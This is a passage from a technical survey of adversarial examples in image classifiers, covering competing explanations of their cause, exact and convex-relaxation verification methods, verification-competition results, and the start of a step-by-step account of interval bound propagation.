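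If this explanation is right, purely linear classifiers should also be vulnerable, and they are. A logistic regression that distinguished MNIST threes from sevens with 1.6% error had 99% error under FGSM at ε = 0.25. Different networks should also make similar mistakes, because each resembles the linear classifier that the same data would produce. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, agreed only 54.3% of the time. The RBF network also made errors on attacked images, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean images.

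Linearity and high dimension are not enough to make a classifier easy to fool, however, because the evidence for the correct class also adds up over the inputs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes artificial images of CIFAR-10 size that are either all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can still separate them under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9. The attacker gains from high dimension only when the classes differ little in each pixel, or when training has put large weights on pixels that carry little information.

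Another objection, raised in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), is that PGD is clearly stronger than FGSM, whereas the two would work about equally well if networks were close to linear around each image. The paper also cites Tanay and Griffin (2016), who attributed adversarial examples to the tilt of the decision boundary, which can pass close to the images along directions in which real images hardly vary. The linear account explains how tiny changes add up, but not why training leaves the boundary so close to the images.

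### Errors in high-dimensional space

A second group of explanations applies to classifiers of any shape. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD restricted to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

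This is because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever direction is called north. In d dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d is 500. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere, and these errors form a cap around the north pole. This cap extends down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the errors puts them farther away on average. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises the distance only to about 0.23.

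This proof assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors. It does not rule out a perfect classifier, and Gilmer and colleagues found one by training a network with squared activations, which suit spheres, on the same 50 million points. With one million points, the same kind of network made no errors in random tests but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for this dataset, built from the distances between points.

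Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of all possible images. Let U be the highest density of that class, where U = 1 means that its images are spread evenly over all possible images. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

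1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1, this exceeds 99.9% at a distance of just 1. But real classes are far more concentrated. If the images of a class used only half the range of each pixel value, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10, and the formula would guarantee nothing below a distance of about 18. For comparison, two images of random noise are about 23 apart. By one measure that Salvatore and colleagues used, the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class effectively vary in only about 10 dimensions out of 3,072, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about them.

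Shafahi and colleagues note that their result is weak for ℓ∞ changes, and they argue that the main cause of vulnerability is the distribution of the data rather than its dimension. Researchers still disagree about this. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that dimension has an effect.

In 2019, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued that adversarial examples follow from a classifier's errors on noisy images. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves an image with d pixel values by about σ√d in total, but only by about σ along any one direction. If the decision boundary is flat and 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond it, the boundary is 2.33σ away. On CIFAR-10, the noise moves the image by about 55σ, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is. Real classifiers do make errors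 under noise, though their boundaries are only roughly flat. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups this argument with others that derive adversarial examples from ordinary errors. The argument implies that a classifier that makes fewer errors under noise should also be harder to attack, and randomised smoothing later used this idea to prove robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues studied the spread of each class region, the set of inputs a network assigns to that class, rather than the spread of the images. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% confidence. The resulting images looked like noise and varied in effectively 3,060 dimensions. A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to nearly every image, including those of other classes. Across 18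 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions. For a few classes of the most robust networks, the search produced recognisable animals.

This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower the dimension as a side effect of moving the boundary away from the images. The figures also describe only the images that the search reached. For any continuous network, the region itself has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to an image in the region, in any direction, leaves the confidence above 90%.

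### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that f(x) tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image to make the average as low as possible. Otherwise, it is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

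Their main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a new class, and change the image slightly until the network predicts that class.
3. Label the changed image with the new class. To a person, a slightly altered dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a second network from scratch on these images and labels.
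5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random, and in the other by a fixed rule that gave every dog, for example, the same wrong label. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
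|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Attacked, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Attacked, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second network did much better, although almost all of its training labels looked wrong, so the adversarial changes must have contained patterns that also help classify normal images. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that relied on the visible animal or object would learn to give the wrong answer every time.

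In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with randomly chosen images and changed each one until an adversarially trained network represented it the same way as a given training image. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially robust. Some of the vulnerability must therefore come from the data rather than the training method.

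Several researchers replied to Ilyas and colleagues. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that small changes can also carry traces of robust features, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. This objection does not apply to the fixed-rule version, because its robust features point to the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the second network was simply copying the first through its labels. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can only be copying the features that the first one uses, as they had originally claimed.

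Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack looked for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still gave the right answer. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the images had the same effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with a fixed rule for choosing the wrong labels. A network trained on PGD images reached 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on images from the new attack reached 2.5%, well below chance.

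Overfitting can produce such errors. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of the black and white images described above, after mislabelling a tenth of them. Once the network had learned nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost any test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted this result and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples are features. They argued that fixing a network's errors would not be enough, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use these patterns from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

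### Too few images, and a conflict with accuracy

A classifier may also need more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in 2018 for classes with Gaussian noise. Salvatore and colleagues report that in this setting the number of images needed for robustness grows at least as fast as √d.

A linear classifier with noisy weights can be accurate and still be easy to fool. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 3.7 in each value. Take a single image from the first class and use its values as the classifier's weights. On a new image from that class, the score averages about 3,070 with a standard deviation of about 800, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who changes every value by 0.5 in the direction that lowers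 the score can reduce it by about 4,700, enough to change the classification of a typical image. Using the average of 14 images from the class as the weights reduces their noise to a standard deviation of about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 1,800, and most images are still classified correctly.

Training on millions of artificial images makes classifiers much harder to fool, which fits the explanation that they have too little training data. But attacks still fool the leading CIFAR-10 network on many images, even after it has trained on 300 million artificial ones, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the only cause.

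Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness can conflict with accuracy even with unlimited data. In an example like theirs, one value of the image is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of 3,072 other values averages 0.07 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that adds up these weak values is about 99.99% accurate, but an attacker who can change each value by 0.14 can reverse all their averages. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong value instead, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

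How much accuracy and robustness conflict depends on the data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, though ordinary training produces one that is accurate but not robust. For photographs, more data seems to reduce the conflict, since adversarially trained networks that also learn from artificial images are more accurate on unaltered images than early adversarially trained networks were. The best ordinarily trained networks are still more accurate, and nobody knows how much of that gap better data or training could close.

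### Features that share units

The most recent explanation is that features interfere with one another inside the network. In many networks, a feature such as "has fur" seems to correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 100 units has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, and storing more features than that, in directions that overlap, is called superposition. For instance, three features in two dimensions can point 120° apart, and activating one then lowers the reading of each of the others by half as much. On normal images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up on the feature that decides the label.

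Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer in the data. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features stored, but dipped where features lay in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both the number of features stored and the vulnerability.

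Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is less direct because they could not change its superposition and had to estimate it. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's outputs into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the outputs of adversarially trained versions of the network more accurately, which suggests that the features in those versions overlap less. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images.

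Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in an artificial task where they knew the correct answer for every altered input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks did succeed, and PGD's changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks also transferred between networks when the data had led both to arrange their features the same way. The success rate on a second network rose from 5% with unrelated features to 98% with strongly correlated ones.

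Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that turns a truck into a car also changes the scores of the other eight classes, and the researchers used the overlaps between class directions in the narrow layer to predict those changes. With a layer of width 2, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With width 10, enough for every class to have its own direction, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though features may still overlap in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

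### Whether a defence is possible

Most of these explanations are compatible because they describe different stages. The data contain fragile patterns, training on limited data adds accidental ones, the network stores them in overlapping directions, and nearly linear layers let small changes to many pixels add up. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects two of these stages, reporting that adversarially trained networks store fewer features than ordinary ones and that the features they drop interfere more with others. This would follow if adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space.

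The explanations do differ in what they imply for a defence.

| Explanation | Is a robust classifier possible? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Yes | Less linear networks, which are harder to train |
| Geometry | Not if images are spread evenly over all pixel values | Concentrated classes and very few errors |
| Non-robust features | Yes | Training that discourages fragile patterns, often at some cost in accuracy |
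| Too little data | Yes | More training images |
| Superposition | Yes | Fewer features or more units |

Of these explanations, only the geometric one suggests that a defence might be impossible, and certified defences show that this is not true for photographs in general. For nearly two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images, for example, the AD-CERT network described earlier provably has no adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. No one knows how much higher that share could go, and none of the explanations gives a limit for real photographs.

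## Exact verification and convex relaxation

A network is robust at an image x with true label y if its margin stays positive throughout the ball. Checking this exactly means solving one optimisation problem for each wrong class i:

minimise Z_y(x′) − Z_i(x′) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here Z_y and Z_i are the logits of the two classes. Only the sign of each minimum matters, so a verifier can stop once it finds either a positive lower bound on the margin for every wrong class or an image with a negative margin. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches one of these results, but an incomplete one may not.

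### Why ReLUs make the problem hard

Without ReLUs the network would be linear, and the minimum margin would follow from the formula for linear classifiers. Each ReLU can be on or off, and the margin is linear and easy to minimise once these states are fixed. In the two-input network used earlier, with the image (0.5, 0.2) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.16, the input to the first hidden unit stays between 0.32 and 1.28, so that unit is always on. The input to the second ranges from −0.62 to 0.02, so that unit can be either. The smallest margin is 0.07 with the second unit off and 0.04 with it on. Both are positive, which proves that the network is robust at this radius.

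Each uncertain unit can double the number of cases, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases, or up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not b" is 1 − b, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

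1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT formula by computing an output for each clause that equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. These outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when every clause holds. Further ReLUs can force the inputs to stay close to 0 or 1. A fast exact verification method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a method that can do this.

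Approximate verification is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius on every network. Trained networks, however, are often much easier to verify.

### Reluplex

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and bounds. Simplex repeatedly picks a variable that is out of bounds and corrects it. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows them to violate the rule output = max(0, input). It then repairs the violations just as it repairs broken bounds. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU's pair five times.

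Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex with a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero, raises the output to 0.5, and fixes the equations and ReLU constraints this violates until it reaches the solution x = 0.5, without splitting on any ReLU. In larger problems, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the state of all the others.

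Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, roughly ten times as many ReLUs as earlier methods could handle. Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the networks, taking an average of 2.7 hours on each, and timed out on the other four. The proofs needed about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Proof time rose steeply with the perturbation radius. At one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and four hours for a radius of 0.1.

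### Mixed-integer programming

Another exact approach writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs have improved over decades. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode a ReLU with input z and output h as follows, where l and u are known lower and upper bounds on z:

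- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the second line forces h to be zero. If a = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The variable a therefore indicates whether the unit is off or on. A unit whose bounds show that it is always on or always off doesn't need this variable.

Good bounds therefore save much of the computation. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and compute tighter ones only for units that are still uncertain. This left an average of 121 of 4,804 units uncertain in one convolutional MNIST network trained to be easy to verify, and each image took 3.5 seconds. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 uncertain units and took 136 seconds per image. Verification time depends much more on the number of uncertain units than on the size of the network.

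This made it possible to calculate the exact error under attack for some MNIST classifiers. The table shows results for the easy-to-verify architecture, trained separately for each ℓ∞ radius. The last column gives the upper bound on this error from the faster, incomplete method in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). All figures are percentages of test images.

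| Radius | Error on clean images | Error found by PGD | Exact error under attack | Earlier upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

PGD comes close to the true error at a radius of 0.1, but at 0.4 it misses a fifth of the images on which the network can be fooled. The incomplete method is also less precise at large radii.

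The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 images. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver determined whether the network was robust at a radius of 8/255 for all but 0.31% of the images. This showed that the method could handle a network of that size, but the network misclassified 73% of unaltered images, too many for it to be useful.

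### Branch and bound

In 2018, Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and the mixed-integer methods are both forms of branch and bound, a general search strategy. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, pick an uncertain unit and split the problem into two, one with the unit on and one with it off.
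3. Compute a lower bound for each part, and discard the parts where it is positive.
4. Split the remaining parts again, until none are left or one of them yields an adversarial example.

A single positive bound can rule out an enormous number of cases, so the search is fast when the bounds are tight. A verifier can also split the input range instead of the units. This works well for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but halving the range of one of 3,072 pixel values usually does little to tighten the bounds.

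### The triangle relaxation

The lower bounds come from relaxations, which replace the exact behaviour of each ReLU with a larger set that is easier to handle. The most common one follows from the mixed-integer encoding if a can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit's input z lies between −1 and 2. The two upper limits are then h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 1 − a. They are equal at a = (z + 1)/3, which allows the largest h, so the constraints become

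h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (2/3)(z + 1)

On a graph of h against z, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The true ReLU runs along its two lower edges. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 2/3. For general bounds l < 0 < u, the upper line is h = u(z − l)/(u − l), and the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph between these bounds.

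This slack can loosen the bound on the margin when units interact. Suppose two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both compute ReLU(z) for the same z between −1 and 2, and the margin is 0.5 + h₂ − h₁. The units are always equal, so the true margin is 0.5 everywhere. But the triangle relaxation constrains each unit separately, so at z = 0 it allows h₁ = 2/3 and h₂ = 0, which gives a bound of 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/6. Because this bound is negative, the verifier can't certify the network, although it is robust. Interval bounds, the loosest relaxation in common use, allow each unit any value from 0 to 2 regardless of z, which gives 0.5 + 0 − 2 = −1.5.

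With a triangle for every uncertain unit, minimising the margin is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. But this is too slow for large networks, because the program has variables for every unit and finding the bounds l and u for the hidden units means solving many more such programs first.

### The dual of Wong and Kolter

Wong and Kolter avoided solving the linear program by working with its dual. The dual assigns a multiplier to each constraint, and any valid choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the minimum. The best choice gives the minimum itself, but a suboptimal one can still prove robustness if its bound is high enough.

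A single backward pass, much like the one that computes gradients, gives a good choice of dual variables. The pass starts with +1 for the true class and −1 for the wrong one, and multiplies by the transposed weight matrix at each linear layer. At each ReLU, a unit that is always on passes its value back unchanged, and one that is always off passes back zero. An uncertain unit multiplies its value by u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper line. The verifier needs the bounds l and u for each hidden unit, so it runs the same kind of computation layer by layer.

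The resulting bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can raise it directly. The networks in the table above were trained this way. At a radius of 0.1, the dual gave an upper bound of 5.82% on the error under any attack, within 1.5 percentage points of the exact figure. The bounds are much weaker on networks trained in other ways.

### Backward linear bounds: CROWN and DeepPoly

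CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) and DeepPoly (Singh et al., 2019) reach similar bounds without duality. They bound each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line is h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The verifier starts from the formula for the margin and replaces each hidden unit with one of its lines. A unit that raises the margin gets its lower line, and a unit that reduces the margin gets its upper line. In the example with two identical units, this gives

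margin ≥ 0.5 + αz − (2/3)(z + 1) = −1/6 + (α − 2/3)z

Both methods set α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. Here α is 1, and the bound reaches its minimum of −0.5 at z = −1. Setting α to 2/3 instead removes the z term and raises the bound to −1/6, the same value the full linear program gives.

In a deep network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The result is a linear function of the image that is never larger than the margin. The formula for linear classifiers then gives its minimum over the ball.

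CROWN also handles other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, by fitting lines above and below their curves. On ReLU networks it certified larger radii than its predecessor Fast-Lin with a similar amount of computation. Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotations of an image as well as to changes within a norm ball.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published two methods in 2018 that use a different kind of relaxation. The second, which works for networks of any depth, starts from the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when

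h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0

The last condition, which means that h is either 0 or z, contains products of variables that make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each product with a separate entry in a matrix and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, as every matrix of true products is. Because the matrix has an entry for each pair of units, the relaxation can account for how units vary together, which separate triangles can't.

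This precision requires a lot of computation. For an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, the matrix has 1,285 rows and about 1.7 million entries. A larger MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 48,000 hidden units, and its matrix would have about 2.4 billion entries. On a small adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 0.1, the semidefinite method proved about four fifths of the test images robust, while the linear relaxation proved none.

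Their first method applies only to networks with one hidden layer and includes a way to train them. On MNIST, they used it to prove that no attack with a radius of 0.1 could raise the error above about 35%. Tjeng and colleagues lowered this bound to 30.81% with their exact solver and found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the images. However, the semidefinite method had certified 372 images on which the exact solver ran out of time.

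Li and colleagues' survey compares how the computation each method needs grows with the number of layers, l, and the number of units per layer, w. It also lists the largest dataset researchers had applied each method to at the time.

| Method | Growth in cost | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | l·w² | TinyImageNet |
| Dual and backward linear bounds | l·w³ | TinyImageNet |
| Full linear program | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
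| Semidefinite relaxation | polynomial | CIFAR-10 |
| Constraints on several units at once | from l·w³ to exponential | CIFAR-10 |
| Exact methods | exponential in l·w | CIFAR-10 |

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 many linear relaxations existed, but it was unclear whether better ones would close the gap to exact verification. Salman and colleagues showed that the existing methods were all special cases of one framework, which relaxes each activation function separately. For ReLU networks, the best possible method in this framework is the full linear program that relaxes each unit to a triangle. They solved this program for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years.

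The results were only slightly better than those of the fast methods. A large gap remained between the errors that PGD found and the errors that the linear program could rule out. Salman and colleagues called this the "convex relaxation barrier". No choice of lines or multipliers can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues had found a similar gap on small MNIST networks, where the best of several incomplete verifiers certified less than half of the true safe ℓ∞ radius.

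The barrier applies only to methods that relax each unit separately and never split the problem. In the example with two identical units, splitting on the sign of z is enough to overcome it. If z is positive, both units output z, and if it is negative, both output zero. The margin is exactly 0.5 in each case, so bounding the two cases separately is easy and gives the proof that a single relaxation could not.

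The verifier can also tighten the bound without splitting by adding a constraint that covers both units. Since h₁ never exceeds h₂, it can add h₁ − h₂ ≤ 0, which raises the bound from −1/6 to 0.5. Real networks rarely contain identical units, but many units respond to overlapping parts of an image, so their outputs are related. Multi-neuron methods compute such constraints for small groups of units, because the computation required grows quickly with group size.

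The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these ideas. The α part improves the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent, which in the example would move α from 1 to 2/3. The β part handles splits. Suppose a branch assumes z ≥ 0. Then βz is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on "margin − βz" is also a lower bound on the margin. The verifier adjusts β to make this bound as high as possible. Both parts still use backward substitution, which graphics processors can run for many branches at once, so the verifier does not need to solve a linear program for each branch.

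Later versions add constraints that involve several units. Some of these come from the search. Once the verifier has ruled out a combination of on and off states, it can add a constraint that excludes that combination and also tightens the bounds in other branches.

### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to thirteen tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, and for each one a verifier had to produce a proof or a counterexample within a time limit. The problems covered networks for aircraft control, power grids and other uses as well as images.

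α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. In second place, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. A deliberately simple entry, which ran PGD and then CROWN with adjustable slopes but never split, proved only 544 properties. Branching and the other refinements therefore account for most of what the leading tools can prove.

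Verification tools now routinely solve some problems that were once hard. α,β-CROWN and two other tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Four tools also solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT to prove that verification is hard.

Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN did not settle, 199 came from six sets of image classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of those sets and on VGG-16, a large ImageNet network.

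| Networks | Weights | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.6–1.1 million | 30 s on average | 25 | 127 | 28 |
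| Binarised, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not certified accuracies. For the first three sets, the benchmark organisers removed images on which a basic form of CROWN could already prove robustness, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so that result, despite the network's size, does not show that verifiers can handle ordinary norm balls on ImageNet.

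The number of weights also predicts difficulty poorly. The vision transformers are the smallest networks in the table but have the most unsettled problems, partly because they multiply and normalise values in ways that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But this set leaves out images with known adversarial examples, so it would rarely reveal that a tool had wrongly declared a network robust, and the judges rejected ten of ACT's answers on other sets. No tool proved any property of the binarised networks, whose weights or activations are limited to +1 and −1.

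The sixth set consists of convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, the set's author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. The author then picked 60 problems for the competition, 18 of them from these failures. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, more than any other tool.

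There can be enough unsettled cases to make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the standard version of one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28% with timeouts on 14.33% of the images, which puts its true robust accuracy between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network's 1,433 timeouts used more than 16 days of computing time.

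## Interval bound propagation step by step

On an ordinarily trained network, interval bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. But they take so little computation that a training algorithm can compute them at every step and adjust the weights until the bounds become tight. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) presented an early system of this kind, DiffAI, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. It builds on abstract interpretation, which proves facts about a program by running it on whole sets of inputs instead of single ones. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, credit the DiffAI team with the first certifiably robust network trained on interval bounds. Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues showed that interval bound propagation (IBP), their method that uses intervals alone, could outperform most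 methods that used tighter bounds, given the right loss and training schedule.

### The rules for each layer

IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, layer by layer. It starts with the pixel values, each of which can lie anywhere from x − ε to x + ε. These intervals describe the ℓ∞ ball exactly, so they include no extra images at this stage. For ℓ2 changes, IBP would have to start from a box around the ℓ2 ball, and in high dimensions nearly all of that box lies outside the ball.

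For a linear layer Wz + b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and its half-width r:

- new centre = Wμ + b
- new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The layer transforms the centre as it would any single input. The half-widths add up whatever the signs of the weights, because a minus sign flips an interval without changing its width.

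A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so its smallest and largest outputs come from its smallest and largest inputs. IBP therefore applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The same rule works for other increasing functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid.

Interval bound propagation uses two matrix multiplications for each linear layer, one for the centres and one for the half-widths, while an ordinary forward pass uses one. Bounding the whole network therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

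### A robust network that IBP cannot certify

Consider a network with inputs (0.6, 0.4), an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- margin = h₂ − h₁ − 0.5

IBP bounds the margin as follows:

1. The inputs have centres 0.6 and 0.4, and both have a half-width of 0.1.
2. The linear layer gives the centres 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Both half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the intervals are [0, 0.4] and [0.8, 1.2].
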